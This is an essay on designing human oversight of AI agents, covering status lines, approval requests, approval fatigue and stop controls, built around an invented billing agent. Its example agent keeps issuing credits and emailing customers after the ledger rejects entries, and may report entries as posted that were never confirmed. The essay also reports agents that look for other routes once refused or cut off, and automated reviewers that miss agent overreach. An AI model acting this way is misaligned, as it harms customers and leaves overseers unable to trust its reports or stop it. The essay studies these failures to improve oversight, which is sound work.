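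How prominently to show an action depends on how large its effect is and whether the user can reverse it. Renaming a file needs only a log entry or a brief notice. A large change that the user can undo needs a notification and a history to review. Before a large, irreversible action, the agent should explain itself and ask for permission.

Yocco watches people think aloud as they use the agent, and notes each question like "Wait, why did it do that?" or "Is it stuck?" In a study of a healthcare scheduling assistant, the screen didn't change for four seconds, and users asked whose calendar the agent was checking. The designers then showed two messages in turn during the wait, and users expressed less anxiety.

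Applied to the billing run, the audit would pick out the contract reading, where the agent has to interpret differently worded price clauses. It could easily miss the ledger step, because a rejected entry produces an error code rather than a guess. The agent does make a choice when it carries on after the rejection, but the team will write that choice on the whiteboard only if somebody asks what happens when the ledger rejects an entry. A team that uses the method for business systems should ask the same question about every step that writes data.

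Yocco's *Practical Interface Patterns For AI Transparency (Part 2)* recommends that when a task partly succeeds, the interface show a separate result for each part, such as flight booked, hotel booked, car hire failed, instead of a single failure banner. It also recommends that the message identify the outside tool that failed. For high-stakes tasks, it recommends a checklist of the agent's finished, current and remaining steps, so that users can see where a delay is happening.

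Yocco's evidence comes from his own projects and is mostly about how users felt. When he tests two wordings, for example, he asks people which feels safer. Their answers are useful because an anxious user may abandon a useful tool, but they don't establish that anyone will catch more errors. One message in the insurance case, "Comparing against 500 vehicle impact profiles", would be just as reassuring if the comparison had gone wrong.

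He also admits that many professionals won't watch the agent work. An insurance underwriter who produces fifty quotes a day starts one, answers an email and returns when it's done. An underwriter who expects a premium between $500 and $600 will accept $550 but investigate $900, so the reasons for the result have to be kept in a lasting record. This check catches errors that produce unexpected results, but it can miss the billing agent's errors, because each credit may look ordinary even when another system lacks the matching entry.

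People can follow an agent more easily when they can see the work itself. In *When to Hand Off, When to Work Together*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave ten professional designers an agent that shared their canvas. The designers contrasted this with agents whose long reasoning texts they had to read, and half of them noticed the agent misinterpreting a task while it was still working. Work on a canvas is unusually easy to supervise because the design being made is also what the supervisor sees. For the billing employee, a joined record is the closest substitute.

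### What happened when people checked an agent's work

*Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of programmers working with agents, distinguishes three kinds of oversight. "Perceived oversight" is how carefully and successfully people think they checked. "Behavioral oversight" is what they did to find evidence beyond the agent's first output. "Effective oversight" is whether they found and dealt with a defect that the researchers had planted. An interface can improve perceived oversight without improving effective oversight.

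*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports similar findings from three studies with 12 participants each. The participants all worked for a large technology firm and had some experience with agents. They used Magentic-UI, a Microsoft research system that browses the web and runs code while the user watches. It shows its plan, a text description of each action, summaries and screenshots, and the user can edit the plan or take over the browser.

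The researchers began by watching people use the system as it was. Participants ran three tasks at the same time, to imitate the way people would use an agent at work. Counting only attempts that didn't run out of time or hit a technical fault, person and agent together got these results:

- Adding a Hawaiian pizza to an online order went wrong in 1 of 9 attempts.
- Saving all of a recipe site's tuna appetizers to a file went wrong in 5 of 10.
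- Working out what a family would save with annual aquarium passes went wrong in 10 of 12.

The pizza error shows how a trace can mislead. The participant had added two side dishes, and the log listed three items in the cart. The participant believed it, although the cart contained only two. In the aquarium task, the agent's most common error was estimating a child's ticket price that it hadn't found. It did this in six attempts, and three of the participants noticed, but none of those three reached the correct answer. Participants also described the trace as wordy and repetitive. Several doubted what the agent was doing but decided not to check.

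Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then tried three shorter displays. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. A text with citations justified the answer, and its underlined phrases opened the matching screenshots. A specification listed the requirements for a correct answer, each ticked or unticked, and the assumptions the agent had made. For the ticket question, an assumption might be that the family didn't want guest passes.

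Participants, eight of whom had been in the earlier study, saw finished tasks and judged whether each answer was correct. They could choose yes, no or too little information, and the full trace stayed available.

| Display | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 s |
| Citations | 52% | 83% | 390 s |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 525 s |

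The specification did best, and participants preferred it by a small margin. But the percentages for wrong answers correspond to 9, 12 and 15 out of 23 judgements, so each display differs from the next by three judgements. Each display also had its own three tasks, and the specification's may have been easier. The specification took about a third longer to use. Participants may have been checking more carefully, or they may have needed context that the display lacked, since they went back to the original trace eight times with the specification, four times with the flowchart and twice with the citations.

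For the final experiment, the researchers recruited 12 new people and built one interface around the specification. Each requirement carried a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if the answer was unknown, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Clicking a requirement or an assumption highlighted the relevant line of the trace and the relevant part of a screenshot. The researchers compared this interface with a copy of the ordinary Magentic-UI trace.

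Every participant judged four answers with each interface, two right and two wrong, and the researchers balanced the order and the tasks across participants. Each task had a soft limit of five minutes. Participants could use the web freely, so they could redo the task themselves.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues report differences as Hedges' g, which divides the difference between two averages by the typical spread of the data, then shrinks the result slightly to correct for small samples. They treat 0.2 as a small effect, 0.5 as medium and 0.8 as large. When participants correctly identified a wrong answer, they took 230 seconds on average with the new interface and 271 with the old one. The spread was about 62 seconds, so the difference is −41/62, or −0.66, which becomes −0.65 after the correction. The confidence interval includes zero, so the time saved might be due to chance.

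Accuracy rose only slightly, from 73 to 77 per cent (g = 0.18), or from 35 to 37 correct judgements out of 48 per interface. The breakdown implied by the published averages is less encouraging than this total.

| | Ordinary trace | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Average confidence when missing an error (1–7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |
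| Average confidence when accepting a right answer (1–7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |

The new interface didn't help these participants catch a single additional error. The improvement came entirely from right answers that they no longer rejected.

Confidence rose most when people missed an error (g = 0.85). With the ordinary trace, participants were noticeably less sure when they wrongly accepted an answer than when they rightly accepted one, but that gap disappeared with the new interface. Supervisors who rely on their own doubt to decide when to look again would lose that cue. There were only 11 missed errors per interface, and the lower end of the confidence interval is only just above zero, so the result suggests a risk but doesn't reliably measure its size.

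Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern with a different design. Their system, HANSEL, picks out the web pages that an agent relied on and presents them as live pages, with the agent's filters and searches still in place, so that a reviewer can try things out. Fourteen participants each checked eight answers, half of them wrong, and submitted what they thought was the right answer. Those who succeeded took 130 seconds on average with HANSEL and 168 with the full log and source links, and reported less effort. When the agent was wrong, participants arrived at the right answer in 19 of 28 cases (68 per cent) with HANSEL and 17 of 28 (61 per cent) without it. The overall difference in accuracy wasn't statistically significant. Confidence was 6.05 on a seven-point scale with HANSEL and 4.82 without it.

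In both experiments, confidence grew more clearly than accuracy. The samples are too small to rule out a useful improvement in accuracy, and neither study tested tasks that change business data. The agents are also dated. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues used runs by GPT-4o to compare the three displays and by GPT-5 in the final experiment, while Zhang and colleagues used runs by o3 and Claude Sonnet 4. Newer agents make fewer mistakes, but the remaining ones aren't necessarily easier to spot. Half of the answers in each experiment were wrong, whereas a reviewer whose agent is nearly always right has less reason to look closely.

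### Why a reasonable process is persuasive

When participants in the comparison of displays accepted a wrong answer, they most often justified it by saying that the agent's process seemed reasonable. One wrote that they could have followed a similar process themselves. The trace was contributing to overreliance, in which a person accepts an agent's output even though it is wrong.

A reviewer can't tell from a sound plan whether the agent carried out each step correctly. A sensible way to find the cheapest flat in Detroit is to open a rental site, enter the location, sort by price and take the top result. An agent that searched Highland Park by mistake, as in one of Zhang and colleagues' tasks, would produce the same flowchart. The flowchart scored lowest on wrong answers, and one participant said it couldn't reveal an error unless a whole step rested on a wrong assumption.

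People also tend to check what is easy to check. In the final experiment, many participants confirmed the arithmetic or saw that the text matched the screenshots, but missed an error elsewhere. These checks had some use, but passing them revealed little about whether the agent had looked in the right place.

The green ticks may have made this worse. The researchers wrote the annotations by hand, in place of software that doesn't exist yet, and based them on the agent's own account, so a requirement that the trace wrongly described as met still got a tick. Software that based its ticks on the agent's reasoning would have the same weakness and would add its own mistakes. One participant was wary of the ticks because they made the system look completely certain.

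A trace also focuses the reviewer on the approach the agent took. It shows the pages the agent opened, but not a better source it never considered. Participants complained that they could check individual facts but couldn't tell whether the search had been thorough. They valued the list of assumptions partly because it reminded them there were other ways to do the task.

An experiment with a different kind of AI supports the idea that seeing reasoning can be persuasive in itself. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025), participants had a relevant piece of information, "personality fit", that they knew the AI lacked. They agreed with the AI in 77.3 per cent of their final decisions when they saw no reasoning, 81.3 per cent when they saw a brief version and 81.7 per cent when they saw a long one. Seeing the reasoning increased agreement even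 though it couldn't have made up for the missing information, and its length made hardly any difference. Shortening a trace may therefore save time without making people more critical.

Hiding the process would also cause problems, because participants used it to find real errors. One noticed, for example, that the agent had never checked whether a reviewer had children, which the question required. They felt lost, too, when the specification separated the evidence from the order of events. The full trace came last when all 12 participants ranked the displays by general preference, but it came first on average among those who ranked them by how well they would help check an answer. Linking each requirement to the exact step that was supposed to meet it, as the final interface did, seems a sensible compromise. With that interface, participants cited a reasonable process less often, but they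 didn't catch more errors.

In the billing run, the agent follows the same four reasonable steps in the same order for customer 23 as for customer 5. An employee who reviewed only the sequence of steps would approve all 30 customers.

### Finding a fact and judging a result

A study of AgentGUI, the interface from ETH Zürich, seems to suggest otherwise. Zhao and colleagues asked eight people questions about what an agent had done, with each person using AgentGUI for one run and an existing dashboard for another. Participants took 90 seconds per question and answered 93 per cent correctly with AgentGUI, compared with 145 seconds and 80 per cent with the dashboard. They also reported lower mental demand, effort and frustration with AgentGUI.

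AgentGUI showed the same kinds of information as the dashboard, but it separated the agent's reasoning from its tool calls and added a timeline of where the run had spent its time. The largest reductions in answering time were 74 seconds on questions about the files the agent had produced and 59 seconds on questions about time. The improvement in accuracy is less certain, because a single score of 50 per cent pulled down the dashboard's average. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their sample was small and rather homogeneous. The agent ran on Qwen3.5-27B, a fairly small open model, though this matters less when the questions are about what is in the record.

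The two results are compatible because the participants had different tasks. In Zhao and colleagues' study, they answered questions someone else had written, every answer was somewhere in the trace, and the quiz included guidance on where to look. A tidier display should help with that task. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study, participants had to decide for themselves what could be wrong. Sometimes the evidence wasn't in the trace because the agent had never visited the right page, and sometimes the trace was false.

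Zhao and colleagues asked questions like "Did the ledger accept customer 23's entry?", which an employee with a good display could answer in seconds. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues studied judgements closer to "Has the agent corrected the 40 overcharges?" To answer that, the employee has to know that a correction includes a ledger entry, suspect that some entries might be missing, and remember the ten customers who don't appear in any log.

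A display can make errors easier to find by running some of the checks for the employee. If the three requirements for each customer are fixed before the billing run starts, software can check them for all 40 customers and show the exceptions. This works because an ordinary program can test whether a ledger entry exists without relying on the agent's opinion. It works less well for checking whether the agent interpreted a price clause correctly. A person still has to read the clause, but the employee would have more time for that if software handled the other checks.

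### A status line for the billing run

Yocco recommends building status messages from an action, the specific item and any limits that apply. For an agent looking for flights, he suggests a message about scanning prices on Lufthansa and United for anything under $600. The same formula gives the billing run a message such as:

> Issuing a credit to customer 27 at the contract price.

This is much better than "Working", and it's true. But the employee wouldn't learn from it that the ledger had accepted nothing since customer 22. The formula describes what the agent is doing, while the employee mostly needs to know what state the customers are in.

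A better line, just after the first rejection, would be:

> 22 of 40 customers complete. Customer 23: credit issued, ledger entry rejected at 10:14:07. Next: email customer 23.

It counts customers, not actions, because a finished customer is what the employee asked for. It reports the rejection next to the credit, so the employee doesn't have to combine two logs to see the problem. It also gives the next action, which in this case is the one most worth preventing. If the agent carried on regardless, the line after customer 30 should group the failures instead of showing only the latest:

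> 22 of 40 customers are complete. Another 8 (customers 23–30) have been credited and emailed but are not in the ledger. The remaining 10 have not been started. The next step is to credit customer 31.

Software should count a customer as complete only when every step has been confirmed by the systems, not by the agent's summary. If the ledger never replies, the line should read "ledger not confirmed", even if the agent reported the entry as posted.

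Other details can be one click away. Opening customer 23 should show the contract clause behind the price, the assumption that version 2 was in force, and the reason for the ledger's rejection. The record should also keep the line and its earlier versions for an employee who comes back an hour later.

Even a well-written line doesn't help if the employee doesn't have the tab open. In the example record, the agent took seven seconds to get from customer 23's contract to the email. At that pace, it would finish with customer 30 in under a minute, while the employee was busy with something else. At the first rejection, the system should therefore also send the line to wherever the employee is working, as a notification that stays on the screen until they open it.

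## Approval requests: when the agent should ask

An agent that requests approval waits until a person allows a particular plan or action, whereas one that only sends a notification keeps running until the employee decides to look. If the billing agent had needed permission for each email, it couldn't have written to customer 23 two seconds after the ledger rejected the entry. But the employee would already have approved 22 harmless emails by then, and might have approved the next one without reading it.

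### Four ways of asking

People use the word "approval" loosely for several kinds of request, which catch different mistakes. The examples below are invented.

| Request | In the billing run | What the person can catch | What they will probably miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of a plan | "Credit 40 customers at the contract price, post each credit, then email them" | A misunderstood goal, a missing step, the wrong customers | Anything that goes wrong in a particular step |
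| Approval of an action | "Credit customer 23 with €84?" | A wrong amount or recipient | An action the agent never proposes, such as a credit for a customer it skipped |
| Clarifying question | "I found two versions of this contract. Which one applies?" | An ambiguity the agent has detected | Errors the agent hasn't detected |
| Escalation to another person | "The ledger is rejecting entries. Can its administrator look?" | A problem the user lacks the knowledge or authority to solve | Whatever the message leaves out |

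The ninetieth action in the billing run is the credit for customer 23. When the employee approves the plan, the agent hasn't read that customer's contract yet, so there is no amount to check. A request to approve the credit itself would show the amount, but the employee would also need to see the contract price to know whether the amount was right.

When a proposed action is nearly right, the reviewer needs more options than approving or refusing it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes two tiers in Amazon's Bedrock Agents. With "user confirmation", the person approves a proposed action, while "return of control" also lets them change its details or add context before it goes ahead. Return of control would let the employee correct customer 23's amount. Refusing the action is less precise, because agents then look for another way to proceed,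 according to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners.

Most pauses that agents initiate seem to be questions rather than requests for permission. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used the company's model, Claude, to classify why its coding agent, Claude Code, stopped work. The most common reason was to offer the user a choice between approaches (35 per cent of stops). Another 13 per cent were to clarify a vague request, and only 11 per cent were to get approval before acting.

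In Claude Code, users reject 39 per cent of the agent's plans but only 3 per cent of its requests to carry out individual actions, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic infers that people scrutinise plans more. That is plausible, but a plan also raises choices that the user may not have made yet, so some rejections are probably the user changing their mind rather than the user catching an error.

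### A simple rule for asking

The following rule is only an illustration. Let $p$ be the chance that an action is wrong, $d$ the chance that the reviewer notices, $H$ the harm if the action goes ahead, and $c$ the cost of the interruption. The agent should ask when

$$p \times d \times H > c$$

The left side is the expected harm that asking prevents. Suppose a customer notice has a 1 per cent chance of being wrong, the employee would notice the error 60 per cent of the time ($d$ = 0.6), and a wrong notice costs €200. Asking then prevents 0.01 × 0.6 × €200, or €1.20, of harm on average, so it is worthwhile if the interruption costs €0.50. If routine approving lowers $d$ to 0.2, asking prevents only €0.40 and is no longer worthwhile, although the notice is just as likely to be wrong. Asking breaks even when $d$ is 0.25.

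At €60 an hour, 30 seconds of work costs 50 cents. If each approval takes 30 seconds, approving all 120 writes of the billing run would take an hour. Without the approvals, the agent could finish the run in about five minutes.

Each approval request can make the reviewer less attentive to the next, which the rule doesn't account for because it treats each request separately. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares two hypothetical safeguards for a coding agent, one that asks five times and another that asks hundreds of times. The one that asks more often is less safe, because by the three-hundredth routine approval the reviewer is clicking out of habit and lets a malicious action through.

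The following numbers are invented to illustrate how large this effect could be. Suppose 20 of the 120 writes each have a 3 per cent chance of being wrong, the other 100 each have a 0.2 per cent chance, and every error costs €200. Asking about all 120, with $d$ at 0.2, prevents €32 of expected harm and costs €60. If someone can identify the 20 risky writes, asking only about those, with $d$ at 0.6, prevents €72 of expected harm and costs €10.

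The harm $H$ also depends on where an action comes in the run. If the agent has misread a price clause that appears in every contract, catching the error in the first credit prevents that wrong credit and 39 more, while catching it in the last prevents only one. For an action that nobody can undo, $H$ includes the whole damage, not just the cost of a repair. The cost $c$ can rise too, because an agent that asks a question at six in the evening may wait until morning for the answer.

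### Scheduling checks over a long task

In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) modelled when users should check an agent's work over a whole task. They first watched eight people supervise commercial agents. Participants usually looked at the result, and if it was wrong, they went back through the steps to find the first error, told the agent how to fix it, and waited while it redid the rest. Zhou and colleagues call this the Confirmation–Diagnosis–Correction–Redo pattern. Seven of the eight participants disliked checking only at the end.

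The model estimates how much time this pattern will take. Suppose the user has confirmed everything up to step $i$ and will next check at step $j$. In a simplified version where all steps are alike, each has a chance $q$ of being right, and the expected time is

$$T[i,j] = t_{\text{confirm}} + q^{\,j-i}\,V[j] + \sum_{m=i+1}^{j} q^{\,m-i-1}(1-q)\,R_m$$

$$R_m = (m-i)\,t_{\text{diagnose}} + t_{\text{correct}} + (j-m+1)\,t_{\text{redo}} + V[m-1]$$

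Here $V[k]$ is the shortest expected time to finish from confirmed step $k$, so $V[i]$ is the smallest $T[i,j]$ over all next checks. The first term is the time the check takes. The second term covers the case where every step since the last check was right. The sum covers each step $m$ where the first error might have occurred. For each $m$, $R_m$ adds the time to inspect the steps up to the error, correct it, redo everything from there to step $j$, and continue. A program works backwards from the end of the task and finds the best next check for every starting point.

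In a simulated 16-step image-editing task, the best schedule had a check at nearly every step when $q$ was 0.70 or lower, and a single check at the end when $q$ was 0.99. The best schedule also depends on the length of the task. If errors are independent, an agent that gets 99 per cent of its steps right has an 85 per cent chance of completing 16 steps without an error, but only a 20 per cent chance of completing the 160 steps of the billing run without one.

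Zhou and colleagues tested the schedule on 48 people from a university community. Participants supervised a simulated agent that shopped, edited images and played a cooking game, in tasks of 8 to 16 steps. Everyone did each kind of task twice, once with the scheduled checks and once with a single check at the end. The scheduled checks cut the average time by 13.54 per cent, from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds, and 39 of the 48 participants preferred them.

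Nearly all of the benefit came from early errors. When the agent went wrong early, the checks cut the time by about 29 per cent. They cut it by about 2 per cent for errors in the middle and increased it by 4.5 per cent for late ones. Each check also took 38 per cent less time than a check at the end, because participants only had to consider the most recent steps.

The experiment is good evidence against checking only at the end, but weaker evidence about where the checks should go, because the researchers didn't test other schedules on people. In their simulations, checks at random points did almost as well as the model's schedule, provided there were about the right number of them. A designer who gets the frequency roughly right may therefore gain little from calculating where each check should go.

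A bigger problem is that the model in effect sets $d$ at 1, as if users always recognised an error when asked to check. In the preliminary study, participants missed an error in 5 of 40 trials, and in the Magentic-UI experiment described earlier, people using either display caught 13 of 24 wrong answers. Six of the seven trials in Zhou and colleagues' experiment contained an error, so their participants had good reason to look carefully.

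The model also counts only time and assumes that the agent can redo a wrong step, but some steps, such as sending an email, can't be undone. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future versions add mandatory checks before high-stakes actions, however reliable the agent seems.

### What users of a coding agent do

In its February 2026 usage study, Anthropic analysed millions of interactions with Claude Code and with its public API, which other companies use to build agents on Claude. At the time, Claude Code asked for approval by default before every file change and command.

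The median turn, from when the agent starts working to when it stops, lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat. Since it didn't jump when new models came out, Anthropic suggests that users' growing trust, more ambitious tasks and product improvements all contributed to the rise.

As users gained experience, they more often let the agent act without asking for approval, but they also interrupted it more often. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, rising to over 40 per cent by 750 sessions. Users with around 10 sessions interrupted the agent in 5 per cent of turns, compared with about 9 per cent for more experienced users.

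On the public API, 87 per cent of tool calls for the simplest tasks had some human involvement, compared with 67 per cent for complex ones. Both figures are probably too high, because Claude sometimes detected human involvement where there was none. Only 0.8 per cent of actions appeared irreversible. Anthropic gives the example of sending an email to a customer, and such emails make up 40 of the billing run's 160 actions, or 25 per cent.

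The difference shows how hard it is to apply these data to business systems. They come from one provider, nearly half of the API's tool calls were for software engineering, and Claude Code is overwhelmingly a programming tool. Programmers can usually test an agent's work before releasing it. Claude assigned the labels for complexity, human involvement and irreversibility. Anthropic's researchers couldn't check the underlying conversations by hand because of privacy rules. The API sample counts individual tool calls, so it can't show whether a person reviewed the finished work later.

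### Better supervision or less checking?

Anthropic thinks experienced users supervise differently, and perhaps better, by watching the work and interrupting when something goes wrong instead of approving every step. Among Anthropic's own staff, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a later study of about 400,000 sessions, also gives this view some support. People made about 70 per cent of the decisions about what to do but only 20 per cent of those about how to do it. Users whom Claude rated as experts set off about 12 actions with each instruction, compared with 5 for novices, and succeeded more often. But "expert" here means someone who knows the subject of the task, not someone with long experience of the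 tool. The study also measured whether the work succeeded, not whether the user would have stopped a harmful action.

The other interpretation is that experienced users check less, which the rise in interruptions doesn't rule out. A user who is asked to approve each action can reject a bad one at the prompt, while a user on automatic approval has to interrupt the agent to stop it. Interruptions could therefore rise with automatic approval even if users were paying less attention. In addition, 17 per cent of interruptions had little to do with errors and happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

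Acceptance rates can't show whether reviewers are paying attention either. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93 per cent of permission prompts, and the company's August 2026 figure is 97 per cent. But if 97 per cent of the actions were harmless, a perfect reviewer would accept the same share. Measuring attention requires including a request that the reviewer should refuse.

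Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid professional testers, who worked on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did no damage. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. With the other numbers from the example above, asking about a notice would prevent €0.27 of harm if $d$ were 0.136 and €0.10 if it were 0.05, both less than the €0.50 cost of the interruption.

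The testers weren't protecting their own projects, so they may have been less careful than ordinary users. Anthropic also published the result to support replacing these prompts. Still, 13.6 per cent is very low, and the decline over a session is consistent with approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention as they approve more requests.

But fatigue can't be the whole explanation, because more than four in five testers missed the command even early in a session. Some prompts may be hard to judge at any time. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found 31 in which prompts showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. For example, a command that runs a setup script looks routine, but approving it lets any code in the script run. In 80 of the reports, including a few of those 31, users had turned on automatic approval. The reports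 can't show how risky automatic approval is, because they don't include users who had no trouble.

People who review agents' finished code show a similar change over a longer period. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten code changes submitted by agents. The approval rate rose from 30.1 per cent in the earlier half of their reviews to 36.8 per cent in the later half. When the researchers pooled the reviews by experience, the approval rate rose from 27.9 per cent in the first tenth to 42.4 per cent in the last, and the average number of line-specific comments per review fell from 1.01 to 0.79. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period.

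Yu and colleagues consider three explanations: reviewers had learned that the agents were reliable, they had too much to review, or they had stopped looking closely. They favour the last, mainly because reviewers who approved more also commented less. This evidence is weaker than it seems, because a reviewer who asks for changes usually has to explain them, so comments would fall as approvals rose even if reviewers read just as carefully. The study does not directly measure code quality, and the agents may have improved.

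Both interpretations can be true, because a programmer can get better at noticing when a whole task is going wrong and also stop reading individual prompts. The evidence that people read prompts badly is more direct than the evidence that experience makes them better supervisors. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, practitioners said they clicked through familiar prompts and sometimes skipped reviews when they were short of time.

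### Letting software answer routine requests

In March, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced an alternative in which another model answers most approval requests in place of the user. Auto mode became the default for new sessions on several Anthropic plans in August. The agent can read files and edit files inside the project without review. Most other actions go through a quick filter, and a slower check examines anything the filter flags. After three blocked actions in a row or 20 in a session, the decision returns to the user.

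The reviewing model blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands in the experiment with testers. It did less well on 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted, missing 17 per cent. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. A request to "clean up" some work, for instance, isn't permission to overwrite its history. Anthropic concedes that the system is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully, and still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to live systems.

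Such a reviewer could easily miss the fault in the billing run. As Anthropic first described it, the model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the tools' replies, because an attacker might have planted instructions in them. It would therefore not receive the ledger's rejection, and the email to customer 23 would look as legitimate as the one to customer 22.

Users can also make the decisions in advance. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people who had no professional software background. All supervised the same simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group decided whether to approve each action, and another relied on an automated reviewer. The remaining participants set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four consequences: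 spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information.

The rules reduced prompts from 18.0 to 10.9, but total time was not reliably lower once Yan included the time spent setting the rules. The group with rules also blocked 20.1 percentage points less of the agent's overreach than the group that approved each action, and 14.5 points less than the automated reviewer.

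Participants chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so most of them had decided little in advance. Of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133 when asked. Yan compared complete designs, so the experiment doesn't show why these people approved more than those who saw every action. They may have assumed that their rules had already dealt with the risky cases.

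### Letting users adjust how often the agent asks

In *Designing For Agentic AI*, Yocco recommends that agents show an "intent preview" before any significant action. The preview lists the planned steps in plain language and lets the user proceed, edit the plan or take over the task. Yocco considers it essential for any action that is irreversible, involves money or shares information with others.

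His "autonomy dial" then sets how much the agent may do without asking. It has four settings, preferably with a separate choice for each type of task:

- **Observe and suggest:** the agent points out problems but doesn't propose a plan.
- **Plan and propose:** the user reviews every plan before the agent acts.
- **Act with confirmation:** the agent prepares familiar actions and the user gives the final go-ahead.
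- **Act autonomously:** the agent carries out tasks of a type the user has approved in advance, and reports afterwards.

For the billing run, the employee might let the agent read contracts without asking but require confirmation before it issues credits or sends emails. This is more useful than one setting for the whole run. An engineer quoted in Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* similarly uses automatic review for his own coding but returns to manual approval when the work affects other teams.

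Yocco's suggested measure of success for the preview is less convincing. He wants users to accept more than 85 per cent of plans without editing them, but users who clicked "proceed" without reading would score 100 per cent. His other test is better because it at least shows whether users read the plan. Users have to list its steps ten seconds after the preview disappears.

Some interfaces automatically adjust when the agent asks for approval. In Amazon Science's prototype, a monitoring agent estimates the task's complexity, the risk and the user's comfort. If the user is a beginner or the data are sensitive, it can add explanations and approval requests, then remove them once confidence recovers. Users may get a notice of the change and can override it. Several participants didn't notice the adjustments until the designers pointed them out. The designers take this as a sign of good calibration,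 but it could also mean people don't realise when the software has removed a check.

*Let the Agent Do It?* identifies a further problem with systems that learn from past approvals. People may approve repeatedly out of habit or tiredness, and a system that treats those approvals as a sign of trust will ask even less often. In the billing run, such a system might record 22 quick approvals and stop asking just before customer 23. A safer design would give the agent more freedom only after later checks had confirmed that its earlier work was right. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) proposes a similar principle and would also require evidence that the system can detect failures and recover safely.

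### Fewer and better requests in the billing run

The agent could interrupt the employee far less often by reading all 40 contracts first, which alters nothing, and then presenting the credits for review in one table. The table would list each customer's current charge, contract price, price clause and proposed credit. Approving it would take perhaps ten minutes, compared with an hour for 120 separate requests, and the employee would see the actual amounts, which a plan doesn't show. Software could put unusual amounts and contracts with several versions at the top, so that the employee reads them before getting tired.

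The emails don't need individual approval if the agent may send each one only after the ledger has confirmed the entry. An ordinary program can enforce that condition every time. When the ledger rejects customer 23's entry, the agent should hold the email and the next credit, and ask the employee and the ledger's administrator what to do. It should tell them that the customer has a credit but no ledger entry, and that no email has gone out.

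By then, the agent has strong evidence that continuing would be a mistake. If $p$ is 0.9, asking even a tired employee whose $d$ is only 0.2 prevents €36 of expected harm.

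## Control: pausing, redirecting and stopping a run

The agent or its designer decides when the agent asks for approval. If the billing agent doesn't ask after the ledger's first rejection, the employee has to step in without being asked, when some of the agent's requests may already be on their way to other systems. The employee could use a stop button, but people who press one may want quite different outcomes, and it can't recall requests the agent has already sent.

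### Five ways to step in

| Act | Effect on the run | Effect on requests already sent |
|---|---|---|
| Pause | The agent sends nothing new but keeps its plan and progress | They go through, and the replies wait for the agent |
| Redirect | The agent continues with a new goal, plan or limit | They go through under the old instruction |
| Take over | The person does the work, and the agent waits to get it back | They may go through while the person is working on the same record |
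| Stop | The run ends, and any further work needs a new run | They go through unless the receiving system can still cancel them |
| Withdraw access | The agent's accounts or keys stop working | A system that has accepted a request may still complete it |

Pausing a run is useful when a quick look at the ledger would settle a doubt. However, the data the agent has already read can go out of date during the pause. If a colleague amends a contract while the run is paused overnight, the agent may resume with the old price, so it should reread whatever it is about to rely on.

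A redirection should specify whether it applies to work the agent has already done. Suppose that, just before the agent starts on customer 12, the employee tells it to use version 1 of the contracts instead of version 2. Eleven customers already have credits based on version 2, and the employee hasn't said what to do about them. The agent could reasonably leave those credits alone, recalculate them or ask. The interface should list the eleven customers and let the employee choose, because applying the change only to the other 29 would leave the batch inconsistent.

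Taking over from an agent causes trouble mainly when the person hands the work back. If the employee issues customer 24's credit by hand and then resumes the agent, the agent may issue the credit again unless it first checks what has changed.

Withdrawing access doesn't depend on the agent's software, so it still works when that software has stopped responding or an attacker may be controlling the agent. Each system's administrator can withdraw access to that system alone. But *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026), a legal scholar's study of how people halt dangerous systems, points out that an agent cut off from one tool may retry, switch to another tool or find a different route. If the billing agent lost its billing account but could still use the employee's mailbox, it might email customers about credits they hadn't received.

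### When a request is already on its way

In the original billing run, the employee stops the run after customer 30, when nothing is in transit. Suppose the employee instead presses the button a few seconds later.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:14:58 | The agent reads customer 31's contract |
| 10:15:01 | The agent sends the credit request |
| 10:15:02 | The employee presses stop, and the agent's software blocks all new requests |
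| 10:15:04 | The billing system issues the credit |
| 10:15:05 | The confirmation arrives |

The agent halted at 10:15:02, and customer 31 received a credit two seconds later. Both systems worked correctly. The agent's software had already sent the credit request when it received the stop command.

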